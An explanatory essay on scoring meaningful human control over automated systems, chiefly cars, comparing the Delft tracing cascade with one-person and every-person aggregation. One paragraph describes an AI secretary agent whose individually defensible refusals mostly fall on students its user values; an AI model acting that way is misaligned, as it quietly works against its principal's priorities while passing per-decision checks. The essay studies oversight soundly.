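# Combining Indicators of Meaningful Human Control: One Score or a Profile

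## What are tracking and tracing, and how are they turned into indicators?

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they control it well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. They need not steer the system or even watch it. A designer, a regulator or a military commander can have this control over a machine that acts later and far away, provided that the machine, the people and the rules around them fit together in the right way. The leading theory of how they should fit together comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Researchers have started to score real systems, mostly automated cars, on how far they meet these conditions. Each system gets several scores, and researchers must decide whether to average them, use only the worst one, or report them separately.

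### From weapons to cars

The idea of meaningful human control began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics argued that robots of the near future would not be able to make the distinctions that the law of war requires, such as between combatants and civilians. They also argued that giving a machine power over life and death is wrong however well it performs, and that it might be hard or impossible to hold any soldier responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, summed up these concerns in the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

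Scholars and diplomats widely adopted the principle, but nobody could say in any detail what made control "meaningful", so neither legislators nor engineers could derive a rule from it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory and extended it to self-driving cars, arguing that a traffic accident threatens life and limb as much as a military operation does. Cars have since become the main test case. They suit this purpose because many are only partly automated and rely on a person to watch the machine and take over at short notice, which people do badly.

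The complaint about accountability is known as the responsibility gap, in which something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who now has to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could to some degree predict and control, and that with a learning machine they can do less of both. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) work with four kinds of gap in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot understand or explain to others the behaviour of a system they are part of. In a public accountability gap, officials who owe an explanation to a public forum cannot understand or explain the system's behaviour. In an active responsibility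 gap, people fail to meet their obligations towards the system before anything goes wrong, because they lack the ability or don't see the obligations as theirs.

The Delft group holds that AI creates a new gap of this sort, though some philosophers deny it. The group also doesn't think that naming somebody legally liable closes the gap. A driver could then take the legal blame for a car that she had no real ability to control and that nobody else controlled either. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

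### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human action, in which a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody across the street who needs help, and agrees that he ought to go, but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement. Somebody who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but she fails the second because the mechanism isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

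**Tracking** is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Here "responds" means that if the reasons or the morally important facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different to match, a sense that comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled its pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record therefore doesn't prove tracking, because tracking is partly about cases that have not happened yet. Measuring it requires varying the circumstances on purpose or arguing from how the system works.

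**Tracing** is the condition that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. For example, a drunk driver is in no state to be responsible when she crashes, but she was when she chose to drink. With machines, the behaviour may trace back to a different person, such as a designer. That person must both understand (or be in a position to understand) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and understand that others may rightly blame them for its behaviour. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each requirement is then met by someone, but tracing fails because no single person meets both.

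Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a car might have a motorway autopilot that works well. It obeys the traffic rules, leaves room for motorcycles, detects when the driver has stopped paying attention and pulls over if she doesn't respond. The engineers know the system's weak points, but their company has moved all responsibility onto the customer through the terms and conditions. The customer accepts that responsibility and believes the car has no weak points. In this case tracking holds but tracing fails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe this division between carmaker and driver as a danger of cars that switch between manual and automated mode.

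For the reverse, imagine a small driverless shuttle. The engineer who approved it knows that it detects cyclists poorly at dusk, and that people will rightly blame her if it hits one. She wants it to stop for cyclists, and the traffic code requires it to. One evening it fails to respond to a cyclist and drives on, with nobody on board to brake. Tracing holds, because the engineer understood both the shuttle's weakness and her responsibility for it. Tracking fails, because the cyclist's presence made no difference to what the shuttle did.

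A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, and so score high on meaningful human control, and still be unsafe or immoral. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the unlawful attack. They count both conditions as met, since the weapon does what she wants for her reasons and she is clearly culpable.

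### Four properties that a designer can work on

Tracking and tracing are hard to build from. An engineer told to make a car "responsive to relevant moral reasons" will ask which reasons, and how one would notice. A group of thirteen researchers, also at Delft, went looking for something more usable. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties:

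1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and its AI stays inside it. Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated mode can work. The moral version adds where it ought to work, and for whose sake.
2. People and AI have appropriate and mutually compatible pictures of the task, of the surroundings and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is in charge while the car's software assigns control to her is the standard failure.
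3. The relevant people have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who may overrule a hiring algorithm but only ever signs its recommendations has the authority and has lost the ability.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to human decisions. Looking forward, whoever takes a decision with moral weight knows at the time that they are responsible for it. Looking backward, an investigator can readily find the decisions behind any given outcome.

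Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the four properties necessary "from a design perspective" but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, while a system with all four might still fall short. They add that each property is non-binary and has several dimensions, and that improving any of them to some extent brings more control. They support these claims by argument. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined cases, an automated car and an AI hiring tool, but nobody tested them against systems known to have or lack such control. They also acknowledge that the fourth property is stricter than tracing in the original 2018 theory, which requires one person with the right understanding. The new property also requires that the trail be open to inspection.

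### Whose reasons, and at what distance

The definition of tracking uses the word "relevant" twice, and the 2018 theory leaves both uses open by design. To give them some order, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a proximity scale, which ranks reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. The scale extends a model from traffic psychology in which a driver plans a route, chooses manoeuvres and operates the controls. The nearest reasons are intentions such as braking now or steering right. The driver's plan to get home safely is more distant. The scale then moves beyond the driver to the reasons of designers, then regulators, whose reasons reach the car as laws, and finally society, with its norms and values. Distant reasons tend to be more complex and to work through nearer ones. For example, the plan to go home affects the car only through particular turns and speeds. Only a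 reason's position relative to the others matters. When somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, it takes around 14 minutes to react, but the intention to avoid a crater is still the nearest reason.

The scale is useful for analysing the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which a car in "autopilot" mode drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. Tesla's defence was that the driver had not been monitoring the car as he was supposed to. The car did track his nearest reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that. It failed to perceive the lorry, and earlier it had failed to register that he was in no position to step in, so it never slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. The car therefore scores high on tracking for the driver's nearest reasons and very low for his intention to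 arrive alive, even before we consider the reasons of the lorry driver or the regulator.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in software agents that act on a person's behalf. Its example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal is defensible because the slot is taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the refusals go to her students, whose supervision she cares about a great deal. An evaluator who checked each decision separately would miss this and give the agent a perfect score.

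Accounts of tracking also differ on what sort of reason counts. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, whatever motivates the person in charge. The commander with the unlawful weapon passes on tracking in the 2018 account but would presumably fail on Veluwenkamp's, so two raters using different accounts could agree on every fact of an attack and still give it opposite scores. For cars, the question is whether to rate obedience to the driver or to what the driver has good reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean towards the latter, since they would have a car follow all the traffic rules and perhaps some unwritten customs, but not one driver's private interpretation of them.

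### From condition to score

An indicator is an observation or rating used as a sign of how far a condition is met. To develop one, researchers break the condition into aspects, look for something to observe or ask about under each, and score the result on a scale. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is not well suited to scoring, because notions like responsibility were never meant to be quantified and will keep a qualitative element.

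For tracing, the Delft group relies on the judgement of raters, who score four aspects from 0 to 5 in an evaluation cascade, a table that carries the lowest score forward. An example car ended with a 2. For tracking, the group has also tried equations, in a simulation of an automated car learning to overtake a cyclist. Many links in that model rested on assumptions, and some had no usable formula. For instance, the equations left out the influence of society's values on what counts as acceptable risk. So the far end of the proximity scale is most likely to be left out when someone turns tracking into numbers.

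The two conditions also seem to need different kinds of evidence. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft dissertation, combined studies of how users of partially automated cars describe their experience with driving-simulator experiments. Data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in particular road encounters. Tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone, which makes sense, because a driver's understanding of her responsibility may not show in how she drives. An evaluator who relies on vehicle logs will therefore have some data on tracking and almost none on tracing.

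Once the scores exist, there are two ways to report them. A composite score is a single number computed from several indicators by a stated rule. A profile gives each dimension its own value and does not merge them. Even a profile involves some merging, though, because "tracing: 2" already summarises several people and several aspects, and the order in which one merges them can change the answer. Here are invented scores, from 0 to 5, for a car like the one with the motorway autopilot:

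| | Understands the car's limits | Accepts responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's engineer | 5 | 1 |
| Driver | 2 | 4 |

Taking the highest score for each aspect gives 5 and 4, and the lower of these is 4. Taking each person's lower score gives 1 for the engineer and 2 for the driver, and the higher of these is 2. The first method can never give a lower result than the second, so any error it makes will be a score that is too high. The 2018 definition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so 2 is the right answer under that definition.

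Several choices remain at the last step. Somebody has to decide whose reasons go into the tracking score and who does the rating. If this car gets 5 for tracking and 2 for tracing, an average gives 3.5 and lets the good score make up for the bad one, while a rule that takes the lowest score gives 2. An average also needs weights, and equal weights are a choice too. Another option is to set a minimum for each condition and compute no total for a car that falls below either one. Because both conditions are necessary, there is a reason to reject any rule that would give a decent total to a car with a zero on one of them, but this doesn't settle what to do with a 2. Evaluators could also publish the 5 and the 2 and leave the last step to the reader.

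## Is meaningful human control a matter of degree?

A tracing score of 2 out of 5 could mean that the car is partly under meaningful human control, or that nobody has meaningful control over it and the 2 measures how far the car falls short. The Delft group's papers support both interpretations. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions and concluded that systems which fail on tracing "are not under meaningful *human* control", however intelligent they are. In 2022 Santoni de Sio and colleagues wrote that exerting such control "is not binary". In their account a system gets a "higher tracking value" by responding better to its controllers' reasons, and a controller is more meaningfully in control the more she knows about the system and the better she can handle it.

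These positions can be reconciled, because a necessary condition can be a minimum level on a scale. Candidates for a driving licence must pass a theory test, but they pass with different marks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated tracking this way. They accepted that somebody may have to set "a reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond, and expected the required level to vary with the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. They also described ways to "enhance" control, such as training drivers better. But they did not say where the threshold lies, or whether a system well past it is under more control than one that only just reaches it.

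### One driver, four readings

Suppose a car steers, brakes and keeps its distance on the motorway while the driver supervises. She knows it loses the lane markings in heavy rain, so she takes over when it rains. She does not know it can fail to brake for a stationary lorry. She accepts that she is responsible for the car. The engineers know about both weaknesses but consider driving the customer's responsibility, so the driver is the only person who could satisfy the tracing condition. A rater gives her 2 out of 5 for understanding the car's limits.

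Drivers like her are probably common. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners, who thought nobody is or feels responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in their cars. Some would have drivers learn by experience, which raises the question of who is responsible for the car while the driver is still learning. Eleven opinions are thin evidence, but the examiners assess drivers for a living.

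The table shows four ways to read this driver's score and what would change if training raised it. The threshold of 3 is arbitrary.

| Reading | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | No control | No control | Control |
| Threshold, nothing graded above it | No control | Control | Control, the same as at 3 |
| Threshold, degrees above it | No control | Control | More control than at 3 |
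| Degrees throughout | Some control | More | More still |

The all-or-nothing reading works well for a single reason or a single fact. For Baum and colleagues, a system either tracks a given reason or it doesn't. Similarly, the driver either knows about the car's weakness with stationary lorries or she doesn't. Her score of 2 is then a tally that mixes full knowledge of one weakness with complete ignorance of another. If the car drifts out of its lane in the rain, she understood that risk, so tracing holds. If it hits a stationary lorry, tracing fails and there is a responsibility gap. An evaluator who takes this view should list the car's weaknesses with a yes or no beside each instead of using a scale.

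It works less well as a verdict on the whole car. If the driver must understand every weakness, hardly any car will pass, and a carmaker that teaches its customers about the weakness with lorries gets no credit until they understand all the others too. If the driver only has to understand most of the weaknesses, or the important ones, the evaluator has introduced a threshold.

If meaningful human control is a threshold with no degrees above it, it resembles a driving licence, which a person either has or doesn't. Raters still need a scale, but only to decide whether a car passes. This fits the definition of meaningful human control, which requires that people control a system well enough to be morally responsible for it. If a 3 is enough to pass, a 5 adds only a margin for error in the rating. An evaluator who ranked the cars that pass would be ranking them on something other than control.

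If control comes in degrees above the threshold, a driver rated 5 has more control than one rated 3. The scale is then awkward because control starts at 3 instead of 0, so a rise from 1 to 2 brings the driver closer to having control but doesn't give her any. An evaluator would therefore have to report whether the car reaches the threshold and, if it does, how far the car exceeds it. An engineer can still use ratings below the threshold to see how much work remains.

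If control comes in degrees throughout, the driver has some control already, and every improvement counts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) comes close to this view. It estimates how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires the person to have "some causal responsibility" for the outcome. But almost anybody in the loop has some. People introduced the word "meaningful" partly to exclude cases like the operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, though he too has some causal responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even a substantial causal contribution may not be enough if the person can't appreciate what the system can really do. The supervising driver could have a large causal share in the lorry crash, because she could have braked, without knowing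 that she needed to.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use degrees differently when they ask that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority. A driver's limited understanding becomes a problem when the terms and conditions make her responsible for everything the car does. The carmaker can fix this by teaching her more or by taking back some of the responsibility. To detect the mismatch, an evaluator would need to score both her control and her responsibility and compare them, since a single rating of her understanding wouldn't show it.

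### What the theory of responsibility offers

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their conditions from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory includes a threshold for responsibility. A person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it was *moderately* responsive to reasons. Coates and Swenson (2012) explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that this threshold sets different standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them.

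The standard for recognising reasons is fairly demanding, because the person must recognise them in a regular pattern that others can understand. Somebody who counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't count $1,001 as one, hasn't grasped the reason. The standard for acting on reasons is much lower, because it requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Coates and Swenson's example is Marcia, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport but is depressed and can't bring herself to get off the couch. She knows she ought to go, and she would get up if the flat were on fire or somebody offered her a million dollars to leave it for an hour. By this standard, that is enough to make her responsible for breaking her promise. Some philosophers think the standard is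 too low. Michael McKenna, for instance, would require more than one such situation.

The bar is too low for a car, because a car that would brake for a stationary lorry in just one imaginable set of conditions would clear it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result. In their summary of the theory, the person must both recognise strong reasons and act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", which is stricter about action than the definition that Coates and Swenson quote from Fischer and Ravizza. The stricter requirement makes more sense for machines, but evaluators can't take the threshold for tracking from the older theory, because the Delft account borrows the idea of a moderate level and then raises the level by an unstated amount.

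Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility comes in degrees above the threshold. Fischer and Ravizza think a person is either responsible or not, and that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson think responsibility does too. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who leaves his friend at the airport because one of his favourite films is on television. Both clear the threshold, but Thomas seems more responsible. Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have had to change for each of them to do the right thing. Thomas would have done it if television that evening had been slightly duller, while Marcia would have needed something like a fire. On their view, the smaller the change required, the more responsible the person is.

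People can also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Coates and Swenson imagine a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old who each rob a shop. Both would have stopped if they had noticed the security cameras, so the same change would have stopped each of them. But the 14-year-old is sensitive to fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently, so she is less responsible.

This way of thinking could give "higher tracking value" a clearer meaning. Suppose two cars both fail to brake for the lorry. One would have braked if the sun had been a little lower, while the other would have braked only for a different lorry, on a dry road and at half the speed. The first car came closer to responding to the driver's reasons, and a simulator could in principle show this by varying the scene step by step. But Coates and Swenson admit that they can't give a complete account of how similar two situations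 are. They say similarity has to be judged as a whole, not by counting differences. A method built on their idea would rank clear cases, but it would not provide units for measuring the differences between them.

Another limit of the theory matters more for the supervising driver. Coates and Swenson's worked cases concern motivation and moral sensitivity. They think it plausible that responsibility also varies with how much a person knows, but they leave this aside for lack of space. The driver is neither depressed nor morally immature, but she lacks knowledge of the car. So their account supports the general idea of degrees above a threshold, but a rater can't use it to determine how much her ignorance should count.

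Coates and Swenson also discuss the objection that, if people who recognise fewer reasons are less responsible, a bigot who can't see any reason to treat others equally seems less responsible than he should be. They reply that a person's present sensitivity to reasons is only part of what determines her responsibility. Likewise, a driver who never opened the manual understands less than one who read it, and if responsibility scores simply fell with understanding, she would be rated less responsible because she hadn't read it. The 2018 tracing condition avoids this because it also counts a person who is "in the position to understand" the system. Raters should therefore distinguish a driver who ignored a clear warning about lorries from one who never received a warning, even if both would get a 2 for what they know.

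### How much control is enough?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that it is "beyond the scopes of the theory" to determine what degree of control makes a person a suitable target for moral responsibility, or how much responsibility she should then bear. They say this would depend on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. Calvert (2025), a member of the group, writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* of both a "minimal level of control" that people must maintain and designs that bring a "greater degree" of it, but he doesn't set the minimum. He recommends building in backups where failure could be catastrophic, and weighing that choice against the consequences of a lack of control and how acceptable they are.

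More scoring would not show how much control is enough. If one car scores 2 and another scores 3, the second is under more control, assuming the raters are right, but both, only the second, or neither might be under enough. A finer scale or a larger panel of raters would place the cars more precisely but leave the threshold just as uncertain. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 38 degrees only suggests a fever to someone who knows the normal range. Doctors could establish that range by measuring healthy and sick people. To set the threshold for control, evaluators would need an agreed set of cases in which somebody clearly was or wasn't fit to bear responsibility, and people often disagree about such cases.

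A threshold may still be needed even if responsibility is also a matter of degree, so that a driver with a little control bears a little responsibility. This view requires a rule for converting control into responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues also leave open. It also doesn't help with decisions that have only two outcomes, such as whether a regulator should allow a car on the road. And small amounts of control may not add up. If four people each understand a fifth of what matters about the car, it may be that none of them could have foreseen the accident. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require at least one person with "sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness", and "sufficient" implies a threshold.

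A threshold with degrees above it therefore fits the Delft writings best overall. It explains why the two conditions are necessary and accounts for the references to enhancing control and to higher values. But the group's tracing score doesn't quite work this way. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present it as the extent to which a car meets the tracing condition, while Calvert describes it as a score for the "presence" of control. The scale has no threshold, so a reader can't tell whether the example car's score of 2 means that control is present.

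### The objection to putting numbers on responsibility

Someone could accept that control comes in degrees and still object to scoring it. It makes sense to say that Thomas is more to blame than Marcia, but it is much less clear what it would mean for him to be twice as much to blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues themselves grant that the theory's notions are hard to measure.

A tracking score depends on moral choices that people dispute. Suppose the driver is late and wants the car to exceed the speed limit. A rater who counts her hurry as a relevant reason will score the car lower for refusing than a rater who doesn't. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that society has to decide which people and reasons count, and that nobody can or should standardise this decision once and for all. Any score reflects one such decision, and a reader who sees only the number won't know which.

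They reply that a partial translation into measurable terms is still worth having, because they want to narrow the gap between the philosophy and engineering practice. They describe the rating table for tracing as a compressed version that policymakers and engineers can expand, meant to give "some quantitative ground" to judgements that would otherwise be purely qualitative. Evaluators can use it to flag designs that overlook human responsibility. In the example, the low marks were for people's understanding of the car and of their own responsibility, so a designer would know to start there. Calvert likewise offers his framework as guidance that nobody should follow blindly.

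This reply is convincing when the scores serve to find weak points. A designer who wants to know what to fix first can manage with a rough ordering, and people make rough comparisons of understanding and blame all the time. The reply is less convincing for a more ambitious use that Santoni de Sio and colleagues also have in mind, where equations for control help to fine-tune a system. An optimiser gives no weight to anything the equations omit, and those in the cyclist simulation omitted society's view of acceptable risk. The simulated car could score better with every round of learning while taking risks with the cyclist that the public would not accept.

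## How does the existing scoring table for tracing combine its scores?

The Delft group developed its scoring table for tracing, the evaluation cascade, out of its work on automated cars. In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) divided an automated driving system into core components of the vehicle and the driver, so that carmakers and licensing authorities could follow the chain of control through it. They also suggested how to put meaningful human control into practice. Santoni de Sio and colleagues later explained the cascade step by step and reported one car's score.

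### From four aspects to one number

The rater considers four aspects in a fixed order:

1. *Operational control*: how far anybody or anything is operating the vehicle.
2. *Human involvement*: how far a person plays a part.
3. *Understanding of the system*: how well a person understands the system and can use it.
4. *Understanding of responsibility*: how well a person understands her own moral responsibility for the system.

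Only the last two belong to the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include the other two because control requires something to operate the vehicle, and human control requires a person to be involved.

The rater scores everybody who might be in control, such as the driver or a designer, on each of four aspects, using a six-point scale from 0 to 5. The scores record the rater's impression, much as psychologists ask people how much of something they perceive. For each aspect, the rater keeps only the highest score that anybody received. The final score is the lowest of these four, which the rater finds by working down the table and carrying the lower number forward at each step.

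The published example is a car that can be in manual or automated mode:

| Aspect | Score | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding of responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car's final score is 2 out of 5. The ordinary average of the four scores is 3.25, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 2.99. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, while the cascade's result is below it. The difference comes entirely from the scores for operational control and human involvement, since the other two scores also average 2.

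The final score is the lowest of the four aspect scores, so the aspects count equally and their order makes no difference. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the cascade as conditional, meaning that a rater asks whether a person is involved before asking what that person knows. This is a sensible way to organise the rating, and it can save effort because a 0 at any step makes the final score 0.

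Taking the highest and lowest scores, as the cascade does, has an advantage over averaging because it doesn't rely on equal steps between scores. A scale of impressions puts people in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The cascade does assume that scores mean the same thing on different aspects, so that a 2 for understanding the system is worse than a 3 for understanding responsibility. To justify that, raters would have to agree on descriptions of each level.

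### What a designer learns from a 2

A final score of 2 means that on at least one aspect nobody scored higher than 2. Improving the stronger aspects won't raise the final score. If the designer improves the steering software of the example car, the car still gets a 2, whereas an average might rise.

A designer can't tell from the final score which aspect is weak, and the numbers carried forward don't always help. The 2 in the last row of the table would appear whether the best score for understanding responsibility was 2 or 5, because the cascade had already fallen to 2. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a 2 for both kinds of understanding, but they don't make clear whether the second is the rater's own score or the one carried down. This matters to a designer who plans to teach drivers about the car's limits. If the score for responsibility is really 5, better teaching could raise the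 final score to 4, where human involvement becomes the weakest aspect, but if it is really 2, the final score would stay at 2. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also don't describe what a person rated 2 knows or what she would have to learn to earn a 3.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, show that a designer who starts with the lowest final score would be right about which operator is worse off but could be wrong about whose problem is harder to fix. They compare two imagined operators who supervise a firefighting robot. The overloaded operator's scores carried forward are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and the inexperienced operator's are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's only problem might be that she can't interact with the robot in time, and fewer messages from it could raise her score from 0 to 3. The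 inexperienced operator might have low scores for understanding the robot, interacting with it and understanding her responsibility, and she would have to improve in all three before her final score rose.

For this reason, Verhagen and colleagues recommend looking at every score, not only those carried forward. The five experts in their focus group also preferred to see the individual scores behind the final one.

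### Machines, and the best driver

The instructions for the cascade call for the highest score among *human* agents. Yet in the published example, Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute the 5 for operational control and the 4 for human involvement to the automated driving system. Verhagen and colleagues' version partly resolves this discrepancy. They score the human and the robot separately on operational control and take the higher score, but score only the human on the other three aspects.

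There is a good reason to count the machine on operational control. The driverless shuttle described earlier meets the tracing condition because an engineer knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for it, but nobody drives it. If only people counted, its operational control would be 0, and so would its final score. That would defeat the purpose of a theory meant to explain how people can be in control without operating anything. But if the machine counts, almost any working automated car will score high on operational control, so this aspect will rarely affect the result.

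Human involvement has a similar problem that Verhagen and colleagues' version doesn't solve. If a rater counts only supervising the shuttle as involvement, this aspect gets a 0. If the rater also counts designing and approving the shuttle, it might get a 5. The engineer's knowledge and sense of responsibility are the same in both cases. Low scores on the first two aspects are therefore weak evidence that tracing fails.

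Raters must also decide what counts as one agent. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. If each driver is a separate agent, taking the highest score means that the fastest driver's score applies to everyone. If "the driver" is one agent, the rater has to choose which driver to score, and the cascade doesn't specify whether to use a typical driver or a slow one. A carmaker would prefer the fastest driver, but a regulator should be more interested in the slowest.

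### When the highest scores come from different people

Taking the highest score makes sense for operating a vehicle, because one competent driver is enough. Santoni de Sio and colleagues extend this reasoning to all four aspects, saying that control may already be guaranteed if one agent performs an aspect perfectly. But the same person is supposed to understand both the system and their own responsibility, and the highest scores on the two can come from different people. The comparison below uses invented scores and doesn't come from the Delft papers.

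The car with the motorway autopilot scored 4 or 2 depending on the order of merging, and the gap can be wider. Suppose a car's engineer scores 5 for understanding the car and 1 for understanding her responsibility, the driver scores 1 and 5, and the other two aspects both score 5. The cascade gives this car a 5, the highest score. The one-person method, which takes each person's lower score and then the higher of those, gives it a 1.

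The cascade would also give a high score to the weapon whose programmers know its limits and whose commanders accept responsibility, although tracing fails in this case under the 2018 theory.

There is a simple reason why the cascade can never give a lower result than the one-person method, however many people and aspects there are. Suppose the one-person method gives a result of 3. Then somebody scored at least 3 on every aspect. The highest score on each aspect must therefore be at least 3, and so must the lowest of those highest scores, which is the result of the cascade. The same reasoning works for any number. In symbols, with *s* for the score of one person on one aspect:

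- cascade = min over aspects (max over people *s*)
- one-person method = max over people (min over aspects *s*)
- cascade ≥ one-person method

The two results are equal exactly when one person scores at least the cascade's result on every aspect, which is always the case when only one person is rated. The gap is largest when one person scores 5 and 0 on two aspects and another scores 0 and 5, because the cascade then gives 5 and the one-person method gives 0. Only understanding of the system and understanding of responsibility have to be scored with the one-person method, since the theory doesn't require the responsible person to operate the vehicle too.

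For the published example, this means that no single person could score above 2 on both kinds of understanding. The car's score is therefore low whichever order the operations are done in. A high score does depend on the order, so a carmaker that reported a 5 would also have to show that one person earned it.

The cascade can also miss improvements. Suppose the carmaker teaches the driver everything the engineer knows about the car, so that the driver now scores 5 and 5. One person now understands both the car and her responsibility for it, so the score under the one-person method rises from 1 to 5. The cascade score stays at 5 because it was already at the maximum. This is awkward because Dutch driving examiners worry about how little drivers learn about their cars.

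A longer list of people makes the problem worse. Adding another specialist can raise the cascade's score but never lower it, even if the specialist knows only one part of the car and takes no responsibility for any of it. Splitting an aspect into several can also raise the score. Suppose three specialists understand the sensors, the software and the behaviour of drivers respectively, and each gets a 2 for understanding the car as a whole, so the highest score is 2. If the rater splits understanding into those three aspects, each specialist gets a 5 on her own subject, and the highest score on every aspect is 5, which counts as full understanding. Since users are free to expand the table, this could easily happen by accident.

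The repair requires no new ratings because the cascade already includes a score for each person on each aspect. The rater only has to compare each person's two scores for understanding before she compares people.

### One person, or everybody in the chain?

The one-person method follows the theory more closely, because tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding. Calvert and his co-authors (2024) refer to "one or more" people, but these people must understand both what the system can do and their own moral role. Calvert (2025) describes the cascade as evaluating how far *each* potential human agent can exert meaningful control. The one-person method produces such a score for each person along the way, while the cascade's final score may not describe any one person.

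Tracing doesn't require one person to understand a modern car completely, so a car can pass even if nobody does. The responsible person needs to know what the car can do and what harm it might cause, and she can know that it misses stationary lorries without being able to explain the software. She can also learn this from others. If the sensor team reports the weakness to the manager who approves the car, and she accepts responsibility for that decision, she meets both requirements. If the team doesn't pass the report on, perhaps nobody meets both. Raters will miss this difference if they score "the carmaker" as a single agent, because the company as a whole has the knowledge and accepts responsibility in both cases.

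The theory also contains a stricter idea, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that designing for tracing means making sure different people along the chain can do their own tasks and know their responsibility. On this view, one well-informed engineer isn't enough, and a rater should look for the weakest person in the chain.

Two crashes of Boeing Max aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. According to Calvert, Johnsen and George, faulty sensors fed a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand or even know was installed, and the pilots failed to intervene. Suppose that one engineer understood the system perfectly and fully accepted her responsibility for it. The cascade and the one-person method would both give a 5, even though the pilots would still be unable to do their job.

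To catch such cases, a rater could use an every-person method, which takes the lowest score anyone received for either kind of understanding. The table below compares the three methods on invented scores. The first number in each pair is for understanding the system, and the second is for understanding responsibility. The other two aspects have a score of 5 throughout.

| Engineer | Driver | Cascade | One-person method | Every-person method |
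|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The one-person method fits the definition of tracing and the question investigators face after an accident, which is whether anyone can fairly answer for it. The every-person method fits an earlier question, whether everyone with a task is ready to do it, but it needs a different kind of score because the driver doesn't have to know what the engineer knows. A rater would have to judge each person against the demands of their own task and decide whose tasks matter enough to include. The cascade is not a reliable way to answer either question when several people share the work.

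### The cascade for firefighting robots

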